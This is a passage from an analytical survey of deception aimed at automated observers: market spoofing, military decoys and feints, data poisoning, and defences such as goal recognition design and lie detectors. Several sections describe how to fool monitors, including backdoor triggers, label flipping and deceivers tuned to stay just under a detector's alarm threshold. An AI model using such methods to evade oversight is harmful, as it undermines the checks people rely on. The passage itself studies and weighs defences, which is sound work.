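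They also tried making learners slightly more eager to trade, so that buyers bid a little above the price the formula recommended and sellers asked a little below it. This raised profits with or without a spoofer, and the false bids' effect on prices faded faster, possibly because more frequent trades gave learners better information. Spoofing still hurt these traders, but combining eagerness with skipping a price level gave them higher gains and better protection.

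Exchanges can also make spoofing less profitable. Some economists have proposed fees for cancelling orders, but critics say the fees would also penalise honest traders who constantly update their quotes, and could slow a market's recovery from a crash. Wang and colleagues instead tested hiding the best few price levels from all traders. A spoofer then has to place its bids further from the market to make them visible, and cannot easily see how many orders are ahead of its own.

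Hiding one or two price levels made spoofing less common in most settings and sometimes eliminated it. A spoofer could try to reveal the hidden prices with small test orders, but this took many attempts and risked unwanted trades. In markets where the underlying value moved moderately, traders were better off with the hidden levels despite losing some information. Where it moved sharply, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because orders were often out of date by the time they became visible.

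## Evidence from war: decoys, feints and corrupted data

Reports of deception in war often fail to distinguish between very different effects. Suppose an army leaves an inflatable tank beside a northern road. If the enemy's software labels it a tank, the dummy has fooled a sensor. If the enemy then fires a missile at it, the dummy has also helped to deplete the enemy's missiles. It has misled the enemy about the army's plans only if the enemy also concludes that an attack will come from the north. A single dummy can have all three effects, but a missile crater beside it is little evidence that the enemy expected a northern attack.

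### Fooling sensors

During the Vietnam War, US forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos, as part of their campaign against North Vietnamese supply lines. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the project was mildly successful at best, and the enemy on the ground easily spoofed it. This is a rare combat case in which the system the enemy deceived clearly included a computer.

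Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a more recent example, a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force set out decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting led it to fire at them, which revealed where its own guns were. When the exercise stopped, Blue had lost more than half its fire units. The winning commander's explanation of the result does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors or the people using them.

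It is hard to establish even that a dummy fooled anyone in combat. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five of Ukraine's Patriot air-defence systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* points out that Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Some of the strikes may have hit dummies, but the officials may also have exaggerated or counted single launchers as whole systems.

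Russia has also faked capabilities. In late 2025, a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses most, appeared with a real R-60 air-to-air missile. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister as saying that Russia later began fitting mock-ups of the missile to other Shaheds to intimidate aircrews and attract interceptor units. The real missiles make the fakes a credible threat, but they are meant to frighten human pilots.

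### Exhausting a defence

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine mix armed drones with cheap decoys, mainly the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar reflection so that they resemble a Shahed (Maurin, 2026, *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*).

Estimates of the decoys' share are fairly consistent from late 2025 onwards. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put it at half in February 2025, according to Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025), and at about 40% in a statement reported in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives 38% for December 2025, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35–40% for large attacks in 2026. These figures are not fully independent, because analysts rely heavily on the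 Ukrainian Air Force's reports.

Anokhin (2026) gives the most detailed count in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. He classifies about 59% of the 54,538 drones that Russia launched in 2025 as armed and the rest as decoys. However, official figures for armed drones began only in September, and he applied the same 59% to every earlier month. His February figure therefore conflicts with the spokesman's statement at the time.

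Decoys can exhaust a defence even when the defenders know exactly how many there are. Suppose Russia attacks a city with 60 armed drones, and the city has 60 interceptors, each of which always destroys its target. No drones get through. If Russia adds 40 decoys that the defenders cannot tell from the armed drones, the interceptors destroy 36 armed drones and 24 decoys on average, so 24 armed drones reach the city. The defenders are right about Russia's intent and know the share of decoys, but they have too few interceptors and cannot identify individual drones. Ignoring suspected decoys is also risky, because some carry explosives.

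The cost of shooting down decoys depends on the interceptor. Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, and that of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Russia launched about 2,070 decoys in December 2025, which cost up to $21 million. Firing one million-dollar missile at each would have cost Ukraine about $2.1 billion. Using one Sting, a $2,500 Ukrainian interceptor drone, against each would have cost about $5 million, probably less than Russia spent. Cheap interceptors therefore shift the financial advantage to the defender, but the defender may still have too few crews and launch sites for a single night's attack.

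The published figures do not measure how well the decoys work. Anokhin counts every launch as either a hit or an interception, so a decoy that ran out of fuel would presumably count as intercepted, and the totals do not include how many interceptors Ukraine used on decoys. The share of drones that hit their targets was lowest in the largest attacks, where it sometimes fell to 5%. In attacks by 100 to 200 drones, it sometimes reached 40–50%. Mass attacks tend to go deeper into Ukraine, where drones spend longer within reach of the defences. Anokhin considers their main purpose to be helping the more expensive missiles get through, so a low share of hits does not mean that they fail.

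Even that effect is hard to isolate. Welsch (2026) reports in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* that Russia launched 15% fewer long-range drones in July 2026 than in June, yet Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of the missiles. Russia had tripled its use of cruise missiles, and Ukraine was short of Patriot interceptors. Earlier decoys may have contributed to that shortage, but so did years of real attacks.

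### Misleading an enemy about plans

On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was serving in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His side did not know whether it still held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day. He knew that Russian forces were listening, so he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker there with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench, which revealed that the Russians had already taken it.

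The call deceived people, and the Ukrainians learned more from it than the Russians did. Maurin has since founded a company that develops decoys, and he argues that deception should target the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. He describes the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal and "not an observed result", and notes that not every targeting chain is automated. He also expects a false signature to work best when the enemy first meets it, though this is also a hypothesis, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognise it.

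Sound played a similar part in an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, according to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025). Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded voices, falsely suggesting that soldiers were there. Armed ground robots and drones then took a trench from an unexpected direction without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. As far as the account shows, the defenders they deceived were human.

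Ukraine's 2024 invasion of the Russian region of Kursk is a better example of hidden intent. Ukraine moved a large assault force into the neighbouring Sumy region, ostensibly to defend it, and had encouraged the belief that it could no longer attack on a large scale. Even if Russian sensors had located every vehicle correctly, their data would still have been consistent with a defensive deployment. Ryan and Singer conclude that automated decision aids must learn to recognise such feints, but they do not report that one failed to do so at Kursk.

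### Hamas before 7 October 2023

Before its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas hid its intent largely by appearing uninterested in war. Reuters reported soon afterwards that Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, and had given the impression that it cared more about jobs for Gazans in Israel than about war. It did not hide all its preparations, as its fighters trained on a mock Israeli settlement that Israel could observe.

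Israeli officials had also obtained Hamas's plan for the October 7 attack more than a year in advance, according to a New York Times investigation published in November 2023. The document, about 40 pages long, described a rocket barrage, drones that would disable cameras and automated guns along the border, and a mass assault by gunmen on foot, on motorcycles and with paragliders. Officials judged this to be beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence agency warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the concern.

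The main error about intent was therefore human, and it began with an error about capability. The officers had the relevant evidence but considered the true plan so unlikely that further evidence did not change their minds. A program that took their assessment as its prior would probably have made the same mistake.

On the day of the attack, Hamas used drones to knock out automated equipment on the border, including cameras and remotely operated guns. This blinded and disarmed the defence but did not mislead it about what Hamas wanted. Reliance on that equipment may have made officers more confident that the border was safe. Neither news report describes a program that calculated Hamas's intentions incorrectly, so the case is weak evidence about deceiving machines.

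### Corrupting the data

An adversary can also interfere with the data a program learns from. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of military AI makes data corruption a possible strategy. The United States uses the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions and other tasks in its conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision aids, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

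In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of enemy AI. One method is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to correct data. Another is a backdoor, which makes a program fail only when a particular trigger is present, so that it performs normally in most tests. Conti considers an insider, such as an engineer on the enemy's project, the most effective way to introduce the bad data, and also the riskiest. He warns that the United States is also vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

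Most of his examples concern misidentified vehicles or terrain, but the same methods could corrupt an opponent model. Suppose a program has records of 100 times when enemy bridging units moved up to a river, and an attack followed 80 times. The program will estimate an 80% chance of attack the next time. If someone relabels 40 of those attacks as exercises, the estimate falls to 40%.

The enemy could get the same result without access to the database. If it moved its bridging units up another 100 times and never attacked, the database would show 80 attacks in 200 cases, which is also 40%. Egypt's false alarms in 1973 misled Israeli analysts in roughly this way. A check for tampering might find the relabelled records, but it would find nothing wrong with the records of staged movements because they are all true.

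Conti's article is a legal argument for a policy and contains no case of a military poisoning an enemy's AI. Such an operation would be secret, and the victim might never discover it, so the lack of public cases does not show that it has never happened.

### What militaries are preparing

Chinese military writers discuss "counter-AI warfare", which Defense One summarises as attacks on an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another to radar, cameras or heat sensors, and to imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on computing power include strikes on data centres and electromagnetic noise that ties up processors.

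Most of these methods would fool sensors or overload computers. Some of the attacks on algorithms come closest to deception about intent. Chinese analysts recommend studying how an enemy's algorithms make decisions, then manoeuvring in ways that do not fit the patterns they have learned. This is the military counterpart of planning a route to mislead a known goal recogniser. It would require detailed knowledge of the enemy's software, and unusual movement might only alert the enemy that something is wrong.

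China appears to be putting these ideas into practice. In 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, and a 2024 study examined how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys. Chinese officers also practise overruling their AI when it gives bad advice. Chinese companies sell related equipment, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, though sales catalogues are not evidence that these products deceive anyone.

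The clearest plan to deceive a machine about intent comes from the Pentagon, which in September 2026 invited companies to design decoy mobile phones operated by AI-generated "personas", according to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026). Phones constantly give off data such as their location and identity. An adversary with access to a phone network can use this data to learn a unit's routine and look for changes, such as a sudden silence, that can suggest a mission or an important visitor.

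If 150 of the 200 phones normally active at a base went silent before an operation, a program that counts phones would detect the drop immediately. To hide it, decoys would have to imitate the 150 missing phones. The Pentagon wants decoy devices that weigh less than two pounds, run for up to 36 hours, and have at least two personas each, eventually four or more. If each persona imitates one phone, the base would need 75 devices with two personas each, or 38 with four.

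Keeping the count at 200 would defeat only a simple program. A better one would check whether each phone moves, goes idle and makes calls in its owner's usual pattern, which is why the Pentagon asked for "realistic patterns of life". At minimum, the Pentagon requires the project to defeat basic traffic analysis, and it ultimately wants to defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI. The first phase covers only a design and algorithms, so there are no results yet against either method.

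US doctrine has moved in the same direction. A 2022 Marine Corps publication, quoted by Ryan and Singer, describes deception as aimed at the human mind, the machine it relies on, or both. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is also becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. However, the Modern War Institute found that Army air-defence units lack decoys and the training to use them, and must get permission to use them from commanders too senior to respond in time.

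### Whether AI helps the deceiver or the observer

Ryan and Singer expect surprise to become harder to achieve in war because observers have more sensors, and AI can compare far more data than people can. Drones and commercial satellites now cover much of a battlefield, and analysts even use NASA's free fire data to estimate where artillery is active in Ukraine. Ryan and Singer cite Jones's Lemma, one of the CIA's deception maxims, which holds that deception becomes more difficult as the victim gains more channels of information.

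A simple calculation shows why. If one sensor has a 20% chance of exposing a deception, ten independent sensors have a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

But ten radars are not independent if the same lens fools all of them, so a camera or a microphone would add more than another radar. Extra sensors also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent sensors has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging honest behaviour, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Ryan and Singer themselves consider the "transparent" battlefield an overstatement, because surprise has still been possible in Ukraine.

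Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that machine learning can favor the deceiver. An army has complete data about its own forces, while its enemy must work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. The army can therefore use machine learning to model how its forces appear to sensors and generate convincing imitations. They imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed real equipment until neither people nor programs could interpret the scene.

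They also argue that the obvious countermeasure, training a program to recognise fakes, would be of little use because the program would need genuine examples for comparison, and the deceiver could spoil these by adding artificial features to its genuine signals. A deceiver could also exploit errors in systems that combine many sensors, because tracking many targets at once is so difficult that the algorithms rely on approximations, which sometimes go wrong. More recently, Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that US officials have said the information environment is already less transparent than it was and that AI will make it worse.

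Geist and Blumenthal did not test a fog of war machine. The most successful deceivers in laboratory tests knew a lot about the observer, but an army may know little about the observer even if it knows its own forces perfectly. The machine would also need feedback on whether its deceptions were working. A spoofer sees prices move within seconds, and Maurin had a drone above the trench, but an army will seldom learn what an enemy's program has inferred. Confusing the enemy requires less of this knowledge than leading it to a particular false belief, so Geist and Blumenthal's argument is strongest for deception that increases ambiguity.

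Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, accept that armies can no longer hide large forces but argue that sensors do not reveal what those forces intend to do. They conclude that deception should concentrate on how the enemy interprets what it sees. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies could not hide nearly two million troops in southern England, so they used false radio traffic, dummy equipment, double agents and a fictitious army under General Patton to suggest that the main landing would be near Calais. German commanders kept reserves there even after the real landing began.

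Bayes' rule supports this view up to a point. If a force would gather in the same place whether it was sent to defend Sumy or to attack Kursk, knowing exactly where it is doesn't change the probability of an attack. More detailed surveillance may still help, because attacking and defending forces need different equipment. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 10%, and 80% of attacking forces bring mine-clearing vehicles to the border but only 20% of defending forces do. Seeing these vehicles raises the probability to 31%. The deceiver then has to hide them, bring them up at the last moment or give the enemy an innocent explanation for them.

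The third view fits Normandy, Kursk and the Hamas attack best. Each time, one side saw much of what its enemy was doing but misunderstood the purpose. But people made the documented mistakes, and Askew and Salinas offer no combat case for their claim that the same approach would mislead AI. They expect programs to do badly when events differ from their training data. That is plausible, since KataGo lost to an unfamiliar attack, but a program might lack the attachment to a favourite theory that kept German reserves at Calais.

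## Defences and the experiments that test them

Researchers have tested most defences against deception only in small games and simulations, and some not at all. A defence can change how the observer draws inferences, the environment it watches, the explanations it considers or the examples it learns from.

### Allowing for inefficient behaviour

The revised formula from Masters and Sardina, which makes a recogniser less confident when an agent wastes effort, scores the agent's efficiency on the most favourable interpretation of its behaviour:

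$$RM = \max_g \frac{c(g)}{c(g,O)}$$

Here $c(g)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for goal $g$, and $c(g,O)$ is the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the observed actions. An agent on an optimal route to any of the goals scores 1. The recogniser sets $\beta = RM^{\gamma}$ and gives each goal a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the usual cost difference. The constant $\gamma$ controls how quickly confidence falls.

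Masters and Sardina worked through two paths on a grid with three goals. For the looping agent, which made the standard recogniser more confident, the new formula with $\gamma = 2$ lowered the leading goal's probability from 98% to 58% after one loop and 34% after nine. On a zigzag path, the standard recogniser gave one goal a probability of 98% and soon afterwards gave another more than 99%. The new formula gave those goals 63% and 60%.

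A feint that looks efficient defeats this defence. In the earlier open-ground example, a traveller who walks straight to the decoy scores 1 all the way, and on arrival the new formula gives the decoy a probability above 99.99%. The pruned route, which avoids every truthful position, still scores 0.84 at its turning point. An honest traveller who adds a 3-unit detour to a 10-unit journey scores 0.77, so a threshold high enough to flag the pruned route would also flag this traveller.

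A recogniser can instead learn how agents really move. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) train a separate model on past journeys to each goal, then choose the goal whose model best predicts the new journey. In one test, simulated travellers had several equally short routes to each of two goals but always took the same one. Given 20–40% of a journey, all three versions of the method identified the goal every time. A recogniser that had learned optimal behaviour by trial and error did no better than guessing.

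The simplest version also did better than the older recogniser with six goals when travellers made pointless turns. With 30% of the journey visible, it scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for the older recogniser. When travellers moved efficiently, the older recogniser scored higher, at 0.87 compared with 0.79.

With enough labelled examples of past feints, this method could learn that adversaries bound for site A often step towards B, which the guard program's model left out. But Elhadad and colleagues did not test the method on deceivers, and their test journeys followed the same habits as the training journeys, whereas an adversary could change its habits. The method also needs a complete list of goals.

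### Treating odd behaviour as suspicious

An observer that cannot tell where someone is going may still notice that they are acting strangely near something valuable. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) defines three such patterns. A loiterer moves aimlessly at about the distance from the dangerous goal where a recogniser would start to rank that goal first. An obfuscating agent moves so that a dangerous and a harmless goal seem about equally likely. A deceptive agent repeatedly goes halfway to the dangerous goal and then heads for a random place.

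The researchers have not yet built an automated detector. They generated examples that could train one and showed them as videos to 30 people. The videos showed robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and trucks and planes delivering chemicals. Viewers could mark an agent as suspicious, stop it or declare it safe.

| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Average steps before marking | Distance from danger when marked |
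|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct route to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

Viewers marked direct approaches to danger at least as often as devious ones, so they probably responded more to the destination than to the odd behaviour. But deception and obfuscation let agents get closer before anyone became suspicious. The 23% for harmless journeys may be higher than it would be in normal use, because four of every five videos showed an agent with a dangerous goal and the instructions warned viewers about sabotage.

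A deceiver can also exploit suspicion. After marking a loiterer, viewers let it take about 8 more actions before stopping it, compared with 2.5 for an agent that went straight to a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues suggest that a loitering decoy could hold an observer's attention while a second agent reaches the real target.

### Noticing that no known opponent fits

A program that cannot work out what a cleverer opponent is doing may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

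The receiver considers only three kinds of sender, one that makes random offers and two that bargain. Refusing a low offer can push a bargainer to raise the next one but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it believes is random. The deceiver starts with a generous offer that a bargainer would be unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the deceiver cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a run of low offers never rules out a random sender.

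The defence adds two checks. One compresses the list of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, because a repetitive list shrinks more than a random one. The other compares the receiver's total income with its income in simulated games against each known type of sender. If no type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer or, in a zero-sum game, switches to maximin play.

The income check catches crude deception easily. If offers range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a random sender gives the receiver 6 units on average over 12 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A deceiver who offers 0.7 once and 0.1 eleven times gives only 1.8, nearly four standard deviations below the average. But a deceiver who knows that the alarm is set at two standard deviations can avoid triggering it by varying its offers and giving just over 3.8 units, which leaves it about 8.2 instead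 of 10.2.

The simulated deceivers knew how the detector worked and adapted to it. They still pretended to be random senders, but their income relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The defence therefore made deception less profitable without revealing the deceiver's type.

Strict settings made the receiver reject senders that really were random, so it lost most of the income it could have earned from them. Against one deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no defence. Alon and colleagues found no setting that was best against every opponent, and they acknowledge that a mismatch can also come from an honest mistake or a poor model.

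### Changing the environment

Goal recognition design changes the environment so that an agent has to reveal its goal sooner. The usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear.

In a hall 10 steps long with two exits side by side at the far end, people can walk all 10 steps before showing which exit they want. A rope down the middle of the whole hall forces them to choose when they enter, which lowers the measure from 10 to zero. A rope only 5 steps long should cover the half nearest the exits, so that people must choose after 5 steps. It would achieve nothing in the half nearest the entrance, because people could change sides after passing it.

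A deceiver bound for the right-hand exit could still enter the left-hand lane and come back. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extended the measure to agents that act inefficiently, whether on purpose or not. If the deceiver can waste at most 6 steps, it can go 3 steps down the wrong lane and return. Any agent that takes a fourth step must want the left-hand exit. Knowing about the design does not help the deceiver, because it is limited by its time and not by the observer's trust.

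The same idea works against the deceptive routes in Masters and Sardina's theory. In the earlier case, two goals were each 10 units from the start and 8 units apart, and deception could last for 6 units of progress. If a fence lengthened the trip between the goals to 16 units without lengthening the trips from the start, the radius where deception fails would grow from 4 to 8 units, and deception could last for only 2 units of progress.

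Finding a good layout is harder in a large network. In *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, Dey, Ruggerio and colleagues (2023) developed a search method that repeatedly rearranges a network's connections while limiting their total length. The method produced useful designs for artificial networks and for one inspired by a real high-security site, but these results provide little evidence of how real intruders would respond to the designs.

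*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) aims to reduce computing time. Earlier methods calculated worst-case distinctiveness for a large number of possible changes. The 2024 method uses gradients to choose changes, with a separate budget for each type of change, and works with any model of how agents behave. However, if the designer supplies a model of honest people, the resulting layout may reveal only honest people's goals.

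Design is probably the most dependable of these defences where the observer controls the environment, such as inside its own base or computer network, but it helps little on an enemy's territory. Barriers can also slow down honest users, and a layout designed to separate two goals may not help reveal a third.

### Probing the adversary

An observer can also act to learn the adversary's intent. In the two-site example, an observer that knows about feints gives site B a probability of 62% after the adversary takes one step towards it. If the observer then blocks the road to B, an adversary that wants B finds a way round 90% of the time, while one bound for A keeps up the pretence only 30% of the time, because pretending now takes more effort. The probability of B rises to 83% if the adversary persists and falls to 19% if it turns away.

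The probe can change where the single guard should go. If losing A would be twice as bad as losing B, the guard should go to A when the estimated probability that the adversary is heading for B is 62%, but to B when it is 83%. If adversaries bound for A also persist 90% of the time, the estimate stays at 62%, although the deceiver has still had to take a longer detour.

A deceiver can easily defeat a probe if it loses little by faking its response. In Alon and colleagues' bargaining game, the receiver could refuse an offer to see whether the sender reacted. A bargainer would tend to raise its next offer and a random sender would not, so a deceiver posing as random would only have to ignore the refusal. Alon and colleagues argue that security systems need to probe users to confirm their identities, but left probing out of their own model. In Suttle and colleagues' path-planning experiments,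 the observer blocked roads, but only to hinder the traveller. How well probing works against a deceiver who expects it is therefore still an open question.

### Keeping deception among the explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Heuer developed for intelligence analysts, compares each piece of evidence with every plausible explanation instead of collecting support for a favourite. Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser adapted it to detect deception. Probabilities show why it matters whether deception is on the list. In this invented case, each number is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true:

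| Evidence | Attack in the north | Attack in the south, no feint | Attack in the south, feint in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks drive north in daylight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Heavy radio traffic in the north | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hidden bridging equipment in the south | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An analyst who considers only the first two hypotheses and starts with equal priors gives an attack in the north a probability of 70%. If the analyst adds the feint with a prior of 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the probability of an attack in the north falls to 21% and the feint becomes the most likely hypothesis, at 71%. The tanks are just as likely under the feint as under a real northern attack, so seeing them does not help the analyst choose between the two.

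The answer still depends on judgement. If the feint's prior is 1% instead of 10%, an attack in the north is still the most likely outcome, at 57%. An analyst who suspects deception too readily can also explain away genuine evidence, as happened in four of Whaley's five cases involving genuine plans. If the deceiver hides the bridging equipment well enough, the method is left with no evidence of an attack in the south.

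Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes a rule for when to commit to an explanation. The best explanation must score above a threshold and lead any incompatible rival by a set margin. In his worked example about a disease outbreak, three explanations scored 0.83, 0.78 and 0.76. All passed the threshold of 0.70, but the first led by only 0.05, and the rule required a margin of about 0.09. The system therefore left the question open, listed the evidence that would settle it, and recommended measures that made sense under all three explanations.

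Pareschi also applies the rule to cyberattacks, where an attacker may imitate another group. If the techniques are all familiar but their combination matches no known group, he treats this as a reason to wait, even when the leading explanation has a high score. An attacker can exploit the waiting by keeping several explanations close in score, or can build such a strong case for a false explanation that the system commits to it. Pareschi acknowledges both dangers and says no method can fully protect an analyst from an adversary who understands it. His examples illustrate the calculations but do not test whether the rule improves decisions.

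### Separating events from reports

Some deceptions change only what the observer hears about the world. Fritzen, Forney and colleagues propose a model for planning that accounts for them in *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*. The model represents the world as variables linked by cause and effect, and distinguishes three kinds of action. An investigation reveals a variable's value, an intervention changes it, and misinformation changes only what later investigations by other agents will show.

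Their example is Mafia, a party game with secret roles. Claiming to be the detective may change how others vote, but it doesn't change the player's role. A program that has only learned that confident players often hold powerful roles might treat the claim as true. A causal model would instead account for which roles give a player a reason to make the claim.

In this model, if a planner receives a false report that an enemy has destroyed a bridge, checking the bridge again will show the same false value. The planner would have to look for effects that the enemy has not faked, such as traffic using another route. This could help against planted files and the forged security report in Tracebit's experiment. It would be less useful against a feint, because the troops really move and only their apparent purpose is false.

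Fritzen and colleagues present the framework without an experiment. Their planning method searches through every possible sequence of investigations, interventions and lies by both sides, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns. With six choices per turn, ten turns give more than 60 million sequences. They suggest limiting the search depth, or using the model only for broad decisions such as whether to bluff.

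### Checking what a proposal would gain its sender

A deceptive offer often has to look attractive to the recipient while giving the sender a reason to break it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, use this to detect lies in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and then move simultaneously. Their detector translates a message into proposed moves. It then estimates each side's future rewards with CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level, and calculates three quantities:

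- The "bait" is how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept its promise.
- The "switch" is how much the recipient would lose if it accepted and the sender broke the promise.
- The "edge" is how much a sender who planned to break the promise would gain from the recipient's acceptance.

Suppose the recipient expects 10 points from its own plan, 14 if both sides follow the proposal and 6 if the sender betrays it. The bait is 4, the recipient's gain over its own plan if both sides follow the proposal. The switch is 8, the difference between that outcome and betrayal. If a sender who betrays the recipient would score 15 with the recipient's cooperation and 9 without it, the edge is the difference, 6. A neural network combines these three values with the wording of the message.

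The main test used 1,000 messages between people, of which the senders had labelled 80 as lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught more lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, and fewer than 10% of those were lies. Flagging messages at random would have been right 8% of the time, so the model did little better than chance. Newer models may do better.

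The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these, it had found no explicit proposed move to analyse. Correcting its translations by hand raised the share of lies it caught only from 24% to 30%. Its one false accusation was against a player controlling Germany who could have profited by betraying Russia but kept the promise. Such errors can occur because the three quantities measure the temptation to lie, which some people resist. In a larger collection of games that included CICERO as a player, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the detector's accusations.

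These experiments tested warnings meant for people, but a program could use the same check before accepting an offer. In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked on language-model agents that play Avalon, another game of secret roles. Before speaking, the agent privately guesses the other players' roles and drafts a statement. It then predicts how each side would react and revises the draft.

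Early versions of ChatGPT and Claude won more often with this procedure than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and removing any part of it lowered their success rate. But winning is only indirect evidence that the agents recognised deception, because the procedure also helped them hide their own roles and argue persuasively. Sobotka and colleagues found that writing a belief into a model's prompt did not reliably improve its payoffs, which suggests a further limit.

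### Training against known attacks

Training on examples of deception may only teach a program to recognise those examples. After Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the loop attack on the Go program KataGo, its developers started some of its practice games from positions that contained the attack. They added new variants as players found them, until these games made up a few tenths of a percent of the total.

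The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much defensive training. New attackers beat both, even when the May 2024 version searched 65,536 positions per move. A human expert could reproduce the attacks. These results cover older versions and do not show whether current Go programs share the weakness.

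The extra-training experiments show that a fair test of a defence needs an attacker who has had time to adapt to it. If the researchers had tested only against the original attacker, the extra training would have looked like a success. Alon and colleagues' simulated deceivers met this standard because they could predict the alarm, whereas the travellers in the *GRAIL* experiments never tried to mislead the recogniser. Cao and colleagues note that standard goal-recognition methods do not address how to adapt over repeated encounters with an adversary. Their own observer learned from every journey.

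### The cost of false alarms

A detector can have a good record in the laboratory and still be wrong most of the time in use, because deception is usually rare. Suppose 5% of movements are feints. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of honest movements. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

Out of 1,000 movements, the detector catches 40 feints and raises 95 false alarms. To be right half the time, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. The same calculation allows a rough comparison of the detectors tested above, if 5% of cases were deceptive:

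| Detector | Deceptions flagged | Honest cases flagged | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical feint detector | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Human viewers of the robot and delivery videos | 88% | 23% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Diplomacy | 55% | 45% | 6% |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector | 24% | 0.1% | 92% |

The last figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm among 920 honest messages. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, in which case only about two thirds of the alarms would be correct. That is closer to the 73% in the larger collection of games.

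A second check can make alarms more reliable. If a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes checked the hypothetical feint detector's alarms, 77% of the confirmed alarms would be correct, but the pair would catch only 64% of feints. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because an unusual movement that is not a feint is likely to set off both detectors.

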